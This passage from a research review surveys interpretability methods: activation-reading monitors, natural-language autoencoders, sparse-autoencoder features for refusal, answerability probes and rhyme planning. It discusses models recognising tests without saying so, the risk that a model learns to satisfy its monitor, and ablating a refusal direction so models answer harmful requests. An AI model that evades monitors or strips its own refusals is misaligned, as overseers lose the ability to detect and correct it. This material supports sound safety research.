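Anthropic's interpretability team is also working on monitors that read activations, partly because a model's written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what it computes. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. Probes are one such method, but training one requires choosing a problem in advance and having labelled examples of it.

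*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) avoids this by translating activations into ordinary language. One copy of the language model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. The method resembles an SAE, but text replaces the list of active features, so nobody has to label features afterwards. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model recognised a test without mentioning it.

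Training does not explicitly reward faithfulness, so a description can support a good reconstruction without being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions still became more informative during training, and they checked their audit findings with independent methods. Such checks matter because the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer they come from, according to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method. The commentary also raises the concern that training a model to produce innocent-looking descriptions could teach it to satisfy the monitor, making the monitor less useful for audits.

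## Refusal: how the autoencoder's training text decides which features exist

The sparse probes for harmful requests may have fallen short because the SAE's dictionary lacked the right features. This is usually hard to check, since nobody knows what the dictionary should contain. Refusal is an exception because researchers already have a direction that largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. They can test how well a dictionary reproduces that direction.

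### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction that mediates refusal in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed it as the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing the direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests too; for example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

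An effect that works both ways across so many models is better causal evidence than researchers have for deception or test awareness. But the harmful prompts are also the ones the model refuses, so the difference of means used to find the "refusal direction" cannot separate a representation of harm from a decision to refuse. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, later work separated the two by taking one direction from the instruction and another from the tokens after it. Some disguised requests suppressed the refusal even though the model still represented them as harmful.

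### Web text against chat text

In 2024 Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues used the refusal direction to compare two SAEs for the same small model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained one on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other on a million conversations between people and chatbots. Both SAEs had 32,768 features and were trained on activations from the same layer over 400 million tokens. The team also put the web text in the model's chat format, so that the SAEs differed only in their training text.

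The chat SAE and the web SAE performed similarly on the usual measures. The chat SAE explained 81% of the variance in the activations on chat data and 74% on web text. The web SAE explained 75% on chat data and 81% on web text.

The team then computed the refusal direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, and computed it again from each SAE's reconstructions of the same activations. The decoder's offset cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

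$$\hat r = \sum_j \bigl(\bar f_j^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar f_j^{\,\text{harmless}}\bigr)\, d_j$$

where $\bar f_j$ is the average activation of feature $j$ on each set of prompts. The difference in the brackets is the feature's weight in the reconstructed direction. The chat SAE's reconstruction was much closer to the original. To measure sparsity, the team took the features with the largest weights and fitted the best combination of them to the refusal direction. The web SAE needed more than 32 features to outperform a single feature from the chat SAE.

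The features with the largest weights were also easier to read in the chat SAE:

| Rank by weight | Chat SAE | Web SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | End of a harmful request, just before a refusal | Formatting tokens, often at the end of a reply |
| 2 | End of a harmful request, often a sexual one | Line breaks, often in text about chemistry |
| 3 | End of a harmless instruction | End of a harmless instruction |

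These are quick readings by the researchers, who looked only at chat data for both SAEs. A feature learned from web text might have a clearer meaning in web text.

They also picked from each SAE the feature closest to the refusal direction. The web SAE's feature seemed to respond to dangerous words such as "bomb", wherever they occurred. Removing the chat SAE's feature from the model reduced refusals more than removing the web SAE's, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. They did not test whether adding a feature would make the model refuse, and they only spot-checked whether the model still worked normally.

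### Why rare concepts go missing

The researchers suspect that web text mentions harm often but contains few harmful instructions. An SAE has a limited number of features, and training favours those that most reduce the average error, so a rare concept can be left out in favour of a common one. Suppose a feature for harmful requests would reduce the squared error by 50 whenever it was active, but was active only once in a million tokens of web text. It would reduce the average error by 0.00005 per token. A feature for a punctuation pattern might reduce the error by only 0.5 each time, but if the pattern occurs once in a thousand tokens, the average reduction is 0.0005, ten times as much. With room for only one of them, training would favour the punctuation feature. In chat text with a harmful request every 10,000 tokens, the harmful-request feature would reduce the average error by 0.005,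 and training would favour it instead.

Kissane and colleagues also trained SAEs on the base model, the version of Qwen from before chat training. An SAE trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text, so the choice of text mattered more than whether the model had learned to refuse. An SAE trained only on users' instructions, without replies, also did better than the one trained on web text. Its features can't have come from the wording of refusals, which suggests that they represent harmful requests at least as much as the act of refusing them.

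*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports a similar benefit in medicine, where SAEs trained on medical text had more specific and more readable features than Gemma Scope's medical features. But narrower text may not always be better. When a reader asked about training only on examples of refusal, one of the Qwen researchers guessed that this would cause more feature splitting, because the SAE would have few concepts to learn and could use its spare features for niche combinations of them. The team had not tested this. The team had previously hoped that researchers could train an SAE once and reuse it for any question, but now thought this much less likely.

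If a search of a ready-made dictionary finds no feature for deception or test awareness, the reason may therefore be the autoencoder's training text rather than the model.

### Another random seed, another dictionary

Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE on each dataset, so they could not measure how much of the difference was due to chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights. They paired each feature of one SAE with a feature of the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, once using the encoder's vectors and once using the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

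Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, each with a dictionary of 131,000 features, shared only 30% of their features. Two SAEs for Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, had dictionaries of about 33,000 features and shared 42%. Even with nine SAEs for that model, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features were hard to interpret, but some had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only this label could predict quite accurately where the feature was active. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, often in other languages. A readable label therefore doesn't show that a feature would appear again in a second training run.

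So it is risky to call a feature from one dictionary *the* refusal feature of a model, because another run might divide the same activity by topic or combine it with something else. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of what the model truly uses. The gap between the Qwen SAEs is probably too large to be caused by the seed, because they used the older ReLU design, which Paulo and Belrose found more stable than TopK. The seed could still have affected which feature came first.

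Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and found that a feature of one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others on average. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features contributed little to the reconstruction, and their labels mostly described word fragments and other surface patterns.

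However, the unstable features as a group covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Any two arrows on a flat surface that aren't parallel can be combined to reach every point on it, so different runs may produce different arrows for the same surface. Two SAEs could therefore rebuild the refusal direction equally well without sharing any refusal features, which makes good reconstruction a poor guide to whether individual features will recur. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs can perform well after training on relatively little text, but need more to learn reproducible features.

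### Settings for fine-grained safety features

The designer's settings also affect which features exist. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looked for the settings that give the most detailed features for pornography, politics, violence and terror. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each with 20,480 features, and varied K, the number of features active at once. They found candidate features by contrastive selection, using queries about a topic and rewrites that left the topic out. A language model then labelled the candidates. They scored each label by the correlation between the feature's real activations and those a language model predicted from the label.

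| Activations | K | Reconstruction error | Safety features | Average label score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 20 | 0.0346 | 366 | 0.37 |
| MLP output | 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 | 0.29 |
| MLP output | 500 | 0.0125 | 775 | 0.31 |
| MLP output | 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 | 0.38 |
| MLP output | 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 | – |
| Residual stream | 200 | 0.0858 | 505 | 0.34 |

Reconstruction kept improving as K rose, but the number of safety features peaked at 200 and then fell to zero, so the SAE with the lowest error had none. Weng and colleagues suggest that safety topics occupy a small part of what the model represents, and that fewer features cluster there when many are active at once.

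The setting with the most features also had the lowest average label score, so some of the extra detail may be in the labels rather than the model. All these SAEs were trained on questions and answers about the four topics, and the best K could differ for ordinary text. The features mostly describe subject matter, with separate ones for the titles and web addresses of adult content. They are useful for seeing how a model represents a risky topic, but few would explain why it refuses. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational, with only preliminary steering tests.

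### Old features that respond to new inputs

The comparison of web and chat text suggests that an SAE trained on web text lacks a good feature for refusal. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue instead that chat training mostly leaves the model's features in place and changes which inputs activate them.

They trained SAEs on the activations of six base Gemma, Llama and Qwen models processing web text, then applied them to the chat versions. The unexplained share of the variance rose by about 5% when they switched from web text to chat text, and by another 2 to 3% from the base model to the chat model. The SAEs remained usable, but on tokens where the two models' activations differed substantially, only 10 to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both.

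For refusal, they used Gemma 2 2B and ranked the features by how much more active they were on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, separately in the base and chat models. Only 5 of the top 64 features were the same. They then combined each set of 64 to approximate the refusal direction. The combination from the chat model had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with that direction, and adding the combination made the chat model refuse about half of a set of harmless prompts. The combination from the base model had a similarity of 0.34 and caused refusals less than 5% of the time.

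This shows that features from a base model can influence refusal, but it doesn't show that chat training adds nothing new. A combination with a cosine of 0.51 leaves $1 - 0.51^2$, or about 74%, of the direction's squared length unexplained. Any new direction from chat training would be in this remainder, because the dictionary contains only what the SAE learned from the base model. The result also agrees with the Qwen experiment more than it first seems to, because in both cases a dictionary learned from web text spread refusal over dozens of features, although one team describes this as a missing concept and the other as a new use of old ones.

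A crosscoder can test for new features more directly. It learns one dictionary for two models and gives each feature a separate direction in each model. If a feature's direction in the base model has near-zero length, the feature appears to be new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the usual sparsity penalty makes many features look new when they aren't, because it can shrink a direction to zero even when the base model represents the concept. With a TopK-style design that avoids this problem, they still found features specific to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Several of these concerned refusal and responded to different triggers. Chat training therefore seems to reuse old features and add some new ones.

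### Refusals for different reasons

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as when a request is incomplete, exceeds their abilities or treats them as human. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled those for unclear or impossible requests.

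Yet steering with almost any of them had the same effect. Gemma refused 92 to 100% of harmful prompts and 93 to 100% of harmless ones. The researchers had chosen the prompts so that it refused 50% of each kind before steering. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals. With the direction for requests that treat the model as human, Gemma stressed that it was a machine, and with the one for incomplete requests, it briefly expressed confusion.

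A small calculation shows how different directions can have the same effect. Let $c$, $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular directions of length one, and suppose that whether the model refuses depends only on $c$, while $a$ and $b$ affect the style. Two categories of refusal might then have the directions

$$r_1 = c + a, \qquad r_2 = c + b$$

Their cosine similarity is 0.5, about what Joad and colleagues measured. But adding either one moves the activation the same distance along $c$, so the model refuses equally often.

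The SAE results are consistent with this. For each category, Joad and colleagues selected the ten features that most often distinguished refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones. Some features recurred across categories, but many appeared in only one or a few. Steering Gemma with the average of a category's ten features raised its refusal rate to 71–100% on harmful prompts and 65–100% on harmless ones, while random features had much weaker effects. Steering with SAE features can therefore make a model refuse more, but it did not make Gemma better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

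The effects are similar partly because the steering is strong. Once a model refuses nearly everything, two directions can no longer produce different refusal rates. There were also exceptions, such as the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen-7B, which left refusals at 50% on harmful prompts and 47% on harmless ones, practically where they had started. Removing the safety direction left roughly 30 to 50% of the refusals in categories unrelated to safety in place, so those refusals must partly depend on something else.

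Noël's directions for test awareness diverged when only the wording of the prompts changed, so some of the angle between the directions for different categories of refusal may also come from the topics and phrasing of their prompts.

Other work also suggests that refusal involves more than one dimension. *Minionese* describes a study that found cones of directions, any of which can control refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that the activations behind mistaken refusals of harmless requests vary along more dimensions than those behind refusals of harmful ones. A single direction may be enough to make a model refuse more or less often, but it is unlikely to describe everything the model computes when it refuses.

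### Refusal in other languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated English prompts into 13 other languages, including Japanese. The refusal directions were roughly parallel across languages, and the English direction affected refusals in all of them. But the models separated harmful from harmless prompts less cleanly outside English. On a standard measure of separation, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.24 in German, Thai and Chinese. So a model can have the same direction in two languages but fail to activate it in one of them.

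Yoruba was the only language in which the models usually complied with harmful requests. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) tested three more languages, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, on Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests before and after Ivanova added the English refusal direction.

| Language | Before | After |
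|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% |

Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts had no reliable effect, even in their own language. Ivanova describes them as too weak or noisy to control refusal anywhere, although the Tajik direction noticeably affected refusals in Belarusian. A likely reason for the weak effects is that the difference between harmful and harmless prompts can contain a refusal signal only if the model refuses the harmful ones. In a language where the model answers nine out of ten harmful prompts, most of the difference must come from something else, such as the subject matter.

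Individual SAE features may carry over between languages less well than the refusal direction does. In a small, informal comparison on Gemma 2 2B, one feature predicted refusal in English but compliance in Japanese. This result is only suggestive, because GPT-4o-mini judged each reply from its first 30 tokens, and a reader pointed out that Japanese refusals may still be in a polite preamble at that point. The experimenter had also picked the features, from a dictionary of about 16,000, for their correlation with refusal in English. At the usual 5% threshold, hundreds of features could pass by chance, and those would lose their correlation on any new set of prompts, even in English.

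## Answerable questions: one concept tested across several datasets

An SAE feature that predicts refusal in one language but not in another may never have represented refusal. Answerability, or whether a model has what it needs to answer a question, allows a harder test of whether a direction generalises, because it takes many forms. A passage may omit the answer, a sum may lack a number, or nobody may know, and these cases may have little in common inside the model. Language models often reply confidently to questions they can't answer, so a direction that tracked answerability could warn that a model was about to invent an answer.

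### Five datasets with the same label

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model on five datasets. Two of them, SQuAD and BoolQ, come from standard reading tests.

| Dataset | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | A passage and a question that it answers | A passage and a plausible question that it doesn't answer |
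| IDK | "Singapore has reported 16 deaths." Where are the deaths? | "Showed the arrest of the prime suspect." Where was the arrest? |
| BoolQ | A yes-or-no question with its own passage | A yes-or-no question with the passage of a similar question |
| Equation | n = 53, v = 90, n / v = | n = 17, u = 38, n * t = |
| Celebrity | How old is the actor Gerard Butler? | How old is "Tania Scott", a randomly generated name? |

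In the last row, unlike the others, the label depends on what the model has memorised. Neither celebrity prompt mentions an age, so a direction for "the passage contains the answer" should classify both as unanswerable. Failing to transfer from SQuAD to Celebrity is therefore weaker evidence against the direction than failing to transfer to IDK, which closely resembles SQuAD.

Heindrich and colleagues used the Gemma Scope SAEs for layers 20 and 31, each with about 131,000 features. They recorded every feature's value at the last token of 2,000 SQuAD prompts, fitted a slope and an offset for each feature alone, and kept the features that predicted the label best. For comparison, they fitted a linear probe to the whole activation. They then applied the selected features and the probe to the other datasets without refitting.

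On SQuAD, the best features at layer 31 were right about 80% of the time and the probe about 90%. On the other datasets, neither method was consistently better. Several features and the probe did well on Equation. A few features matched the probe on IDK, and a few did well on Celebrity, where the probe did badly. The features did badly on BoolQ. Both methods were generally worse at layer 20.

When the researchers searched each dataset separately, they found a feature for each one that was over 80% accurate on its own, but these were often not the features that the SQuAD search had picked. Some of them may respond to surface cues. For example, the invented names in Celebrity combine the most common North American first names and surnames, so a feature for common surnames could score well there. Combining up to five features raised accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it did no better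 than the best single feature.

Heindrich and colleagues trained the probe ten times, each time on a different random sample of SQuAD. Its accuracy on the other datasets varied strongly from one sample to the next, even though the ten directions were very similar. Rewording the prompt template in five ways hardly affected either method, so the probe was unstable only when the kind of question changed.

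### A fixed feature and a fitted direction

A small calculation shows how nearly identical probes can behave so differently. Let $u$ and $n$ be perpendicular directions of length one, and let $a$ be +1 for an unanswerable question and −1 for an answerable one. Suppose that $n$ represents how unfamiliar a name is, which hardly matters in SQuAD, so the training activations are roughly $h = a\,u$. Chance differences between two training samples might then give the probes

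$$w_1 = u + 0.1\,n, \qquad w_2 = u - 0.1\,n$$

Their cosine similarity is 0.98, and on SQuAD both give the score $a$. In a dataset about celebrities, unfamiliar names accompany the unanswerable questions, and the activations might be $h = a\,u + 15a\,n$. The scores are now

$$w_1 \cdot h = 2.5a, \qquad w_2 \cdot h = -0.5a$$

so one probe classifies every question correctly and the other classifies every question wrongly. Nothing in the training data could have revealed which was which.

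An SAE feature's direction can't drift in this way, because it was fixed before anyone collected the SQuAD prompts. A new sample of prompts can change only which feature the researcher picks, along with its slope and offset. If a feature for a mismatch between question and passage scores 0.80 on SQuAD and a feature for missing knowledge scores 0.79, the search will pick the first even if only the second works on other datasets. Retraining the SAE could also change which features are available, as the comparisons of random seeds showed. Heindrich and colleagues report the variation over ten samples only for the probes, so they did not measure how often the search would have picked a different feature.

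In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds of failure on artificial activations built from known concepts. In their simplest example, the training data pairs concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never 1 with 3. A probe for concept 1 can then rely on concept 2 and fail when 1 appears with 3. SAEs also failed on new combinations, mainly because their dictionaries contained substantially wrong directions. Replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best sparse code for each input did not help while the dictionary stayed the same. With the true dictionary, that search reached an accuracy of about 0.97 on the new combinations. No comparable test exists for real language, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts.

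### Which kinds of unanswerable question belong together

It is unclear from the five datasets whether the methods failed or answerability is several concepts. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) grouped six datasets by the reason a question has no answer, with two datasets for each reason. They then trained linear probes on six recent open models. Probes transferred well between datasets that shared a reason. The AUROC was 0.77 to 0.97 between two sets of mathematics problems with missing information, and 0.77 to 0.90 between SQuAD and MuSiQue, a reading test whose questions require several facts.

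How well probes transferred between datasets whose questions were unanswerable for different reasons depended on the model and the layer. AUROC ranged from 0.38 to 0.94 for transfer between mathematics and SQuAD. SelfAware includes questions nobody can settle, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics. Probes trained on it reached an AUROC of about 0.995 on SelfAware itself, but 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the mathematics sets.

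Kamiński and colleagues consider it unresolved whether models represent "nobody knows" separately from "something is missing". A classifier that sees only word frequencies scores 0.94 on SelfAware, because the dataset's answerable questions come from ordinary quizzes and its unanswerable ones were written separately. When the researchers removed the part of the activations that word frequencies can predict, transfer to that mathematics set rose above 0.65 in three of the six models.

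They also tried the probes on conversations in which a user reveals a task one detail at a time. At the middle and late layers, where the probes work best on single questions, the probes' AUROC was between 0.20 and 0.55 in three of four models, so they often ranked incomplete requests as more answerable than complete ones. Probes trained on such conversations did much better, but a classifier that counted the user's words did at least as well.

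Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, report more stable transfer among four reading datasets. They computed a difference-of-means direction at many layers and tokens, added each direction to the activation, and kept the one that most increased the probability that the model would write "unanswerable". On datasets not used to find the direction, the share of unanswerable questions detected fell by an average of 7.4%, compared with 30.2% for logistic regression.

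One reason, suggested by the calculation above, may be that logistic regression can put a large weight on a direction along which the training activations barely vary, whereas the difference of means does not magnify such directions. Choosing by steering may also have helped, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. However, logistic regression transferred better to MuSiQue on a measure that counts both kinds of question.

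Much of the remaining drop in performance came from the threshold. The direction still separated answerable from unanswerable questions in each dataset, but at different values. Resetting the threshold on labelled examples from the new dataset brought performance to within 2.6% of a direction found on that dataset. A developer without such labels could not make this correction. The same problem may have lowered the accuracies reported by Heindrich and colleagues, who kept the threshold from SQuAD.

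Adding the direction at the highest strength made the models decline 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also 95.2% of answerable ones. The direction therefore controls whether a model abstains, but does not make it more accurate about when to abstain. All the prompts instructed the model to write "unanswerable" when the passage lacked the answer, so the direction may partly represent a tendency to write that word.

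### Detecting answers that the model has invented

Detecting hallucinations, or invented content, is a related but broader task, because a model can also invent an answer to an answerable question. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of model responses that people have checked against source material. Among the LLaMA-2 7B responses, 86% of texts written from structured data contained hallucinations, compared with 52% of answers to questions and 46% of summaries.

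A rule that flags all texts written from structured data, and no others, had an AUROC of 0.71, almost as high as a leading detector's 0.73 to 0.75. Logistic regression on activations scored 0.80 overall but only 0.64 to 0.69 within each task. When Dubanowska and colleagues applied detectors trained on RAGTruth to SQuAD, logistic regression scored 0.51 and a classifier using SAE features scored 0.48, neither better than guessing.

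Probes sometimes do transfer well to a new dataset. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports that probes trained on RAGTruth scored 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's question-answering data. They scored only 0.64 to 0.70 on HaluEval's summaries, although RAGTruth also contains summaries, so having a task of the same name in the training data evidently did not ensure good transfer.

### Sparse probes on 113 tasks

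The DeepMind comparison on harmful requests and the work on answerability each cover one concept, and SAEs might do better on others. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognising ungrammatical sentences, spam, front-page headlines, programming languages and the sport an athlete plays. They worked mainly with layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Their SAE probes applied logistic regression to the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines applied logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, including a small neural network, directly to the model's activations.

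Trying enough methods and reporting the best test score will make almost any added method look useful. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used validation data to choose the best baseline for each task, recorded its test score, and then repeated the process with SAE probes among the candidates. With plentiful, balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

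They had expected SAEs to help when data was poor, because using a few meaningful features should reduce overfitting. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any setting. To simulate bad labels, they flipped up to half of the training labels at random. They compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression in this test, because corrupted validation data was not a reliable basis for choosing between methods. Logistic regression did better on average, both in this test and on eight tasks where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for instance in language.

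One exception is consistent with the difference between fixed and fitted directions. A single feature for ungrammatical text led the team to suspect errors in CoLA, a standard set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On these disputed sentences, classifiers with more freedom to fit the original labels did worse: the single feature did best, followed by a probe with 128 features and then logistic regression on the activations. The single-feature classifier fits only a slope and an offset, so it has little room to learn labelling errors. Over all the sentences, however, the three classifiers had about the same accuracy.

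Another feature showed that AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a full stop and human ones with a space. The team later found both faults by examining the texts that ordinary logistic regression scored highest. In a post about the paper, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels write that the SAE still made such faults considerably easier to find, because tools for browsing its features already exist.

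### A living-room feature that misses French

One of the eight shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. A feature labelled as mentions of living rooms or parlours did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64. They then gave the model the phrase in 15 other languages. The feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

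The label correctly described the English examples, but it suggested that the feature detected a concept. A reader could not have known from the label that the feature detected something closer to an English phrase.

The team also tested whether irrelevant features were to blame for poor transfer. For three of the shifted tasks they took the eight features that differed most between the classes, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet label them, and asked OpenAI's o1 to rank the labels by relevance and put likely spurious ones last. They then trained probes on the top one, two and so on up to eight. Four of the features for the living-room task show how unreliable the ranking was:

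| Label | o1's rank | AUROC in English | AUROC in French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours | 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Locations, particularly indoor spaces | 2 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Computer systems and engineering | 7 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Laboratory objects and materials | 8 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The feature that o1 considered least relevant transferred best. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that either the feature's label is poor or the French test set contains a cue of its own.

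Keeping only the top feature raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for living rooms and by 0.052 for a task about whether a sentence answers a question. It failed for recognising politicians, which seemed to need all eight features. Even where it worked, it recovered only a small part of what the probes had lost, so the team concluded that the main problem was that the relevant features did not carry over, rather than that the probes used spurious ones.

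### Better results on toxicity and jailbreaks

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a different method. They used every feature across all tokens, rather than a few features at the last token. They summed each feature's activation over the tokens, set each sum to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on the results. On safety-related tasks such as detecting toxic language and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals), this usually outperformed both word frequencies and a probe on the last token's activation. F1 scores, which combine the share of positives found with the share of positive predictions that are correct, typically exceeded 0.8.

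For toxicity they also tested transfer between languages. Classifiers trained on English worked reasonably well in Spanish, Russian and German, though F1 was 15 to 20% lower than for classifiers trained on the target language. Translating the text into English first did not help. So SAE features can be useful across languages, even though the living-room feature failed in French. Many features may respond to toxicity, some of them in several languages, and a classifier that uses the whole dictionary can benefit from all of them.

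The comparison favours the SAE, however, because its classifier used every token and the activation probe used only one. Kantamneni and colleagues had found that, on 60 of their tasks, taking each feature's highest value across the prompt raised the share that SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also combine tokens, through a probe that learns how much weight to give each one. Converting features to 0 or 1 made their SAE probes worse.

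The SAE classifiers were also not consistently better at transferring across languages. They reached the highest scores but varied more than the activation probes, and classifiers using only 10 to 50 selected features had a higher average. Gallifant and colleagues list robustness to new domains as future work.

In another experiment, closer to answerability, they predicted from the prompt whether the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B would answer a factual question correctly. With the right supporting passage, F1 exceeded 0.8, and it fell by about 20% when they swapped the question or the subject. Features from the 2-billion-parameter model predicted the larger model's success about as well as its own features did. This would help in using small models to monitor large ones, but it also suggests that the classifier may detect which questions are hard for any model, rather than which ones the 9B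 model in particular can answer.

### More active features on unfamiliar text

An SAE learns its features from a particular range of activations, and text from a new domain may produce activations outside that range. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied this in *At the Edge of Understanding*. They trained a small GPT-2 on simple children's stories without spelling mistakes, so that any typo would be new to it, and trained SAEs on its activations for the same stories. They then added typos to test stories. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more features became active at layer 6. The SAEs also often reconstructed the activations of unfamiliar text less accurately.

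Llama 3.1 8B showed the same increase in active features when questions contained typos. With typos in 5% of the words, its accuracy on MMLU fell from 66.7% to 51.0%.

Suresh and colleagues describe the extra features as largely spurious. That is plausible for the small model, whose training data contained no typos, but Llama was trained on plenty of misspelt text and may have features that correctly represent misspellings. Either explanation is a concern for anyone using a single feature as a detector, because the feature may activate on unfamiliar text for reasons its label does not cover.

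They combined the two signs of unfamiliarity in one score:

$$\frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{s} + \sum_j f_j \log\frac{1 - p_j}{p_j}$$

Here $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training text, and $p_j$ is the share of training examples on which feature $j$ was active. A rare feature adds a lot to the score, and one active half the time adds nothing. Such a score could in principle help detect when a probe or feature is being used outside the domain where it was tested. But the small model's average score rose only about 8%, from 527.9 to 568.7, when half of the words had typos. When a fifth of the words had typos, the scores overlapped considerably with those of the training text.

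## Planning a rhyme: information that is present but not always used

Harmfulness and answerability are properties of a prompt the model has already read, whereas a plan concerns words it has not yet written. A model could improvise a rhyming line, choosing each word as it comes and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could plan the line by choosing the last word first and building towards it. The finished line may look the same either way, so telling the two apart requires evidence from inside the model.

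### "Rabbit" before the line begins

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes a couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to trace which features led to the last word. At the line break, the token that ends the first line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which later helped produce the final word. This happened before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise.

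Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model more likely to end the line with "habit". It also changed the words leading up to it, giving "His hunger was a powerful habit". In the original line, the "rabbit" features had promoted the word "like" by activating features for comparisons. The researchers also suppressed both planned words and added a feature for "green" at one token position at a time. This changed the last word only at the line break.

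They then added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. Adding a feature shows that the model can write towards a word the researchers chose. Suppressing its own "rabbit" features gives better evidence that it does so without intervention.

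Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. This may be because the transcoder lacked the right features, or because the model does not always plan. They also report that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are successes. The carrot couplet therefore shows that a model can plan a rhyme, but not how often models do so.

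### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned this case into a general definition. Latent planning is planning that a model does not write out. It requires an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept, further ahead than the next token.
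- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

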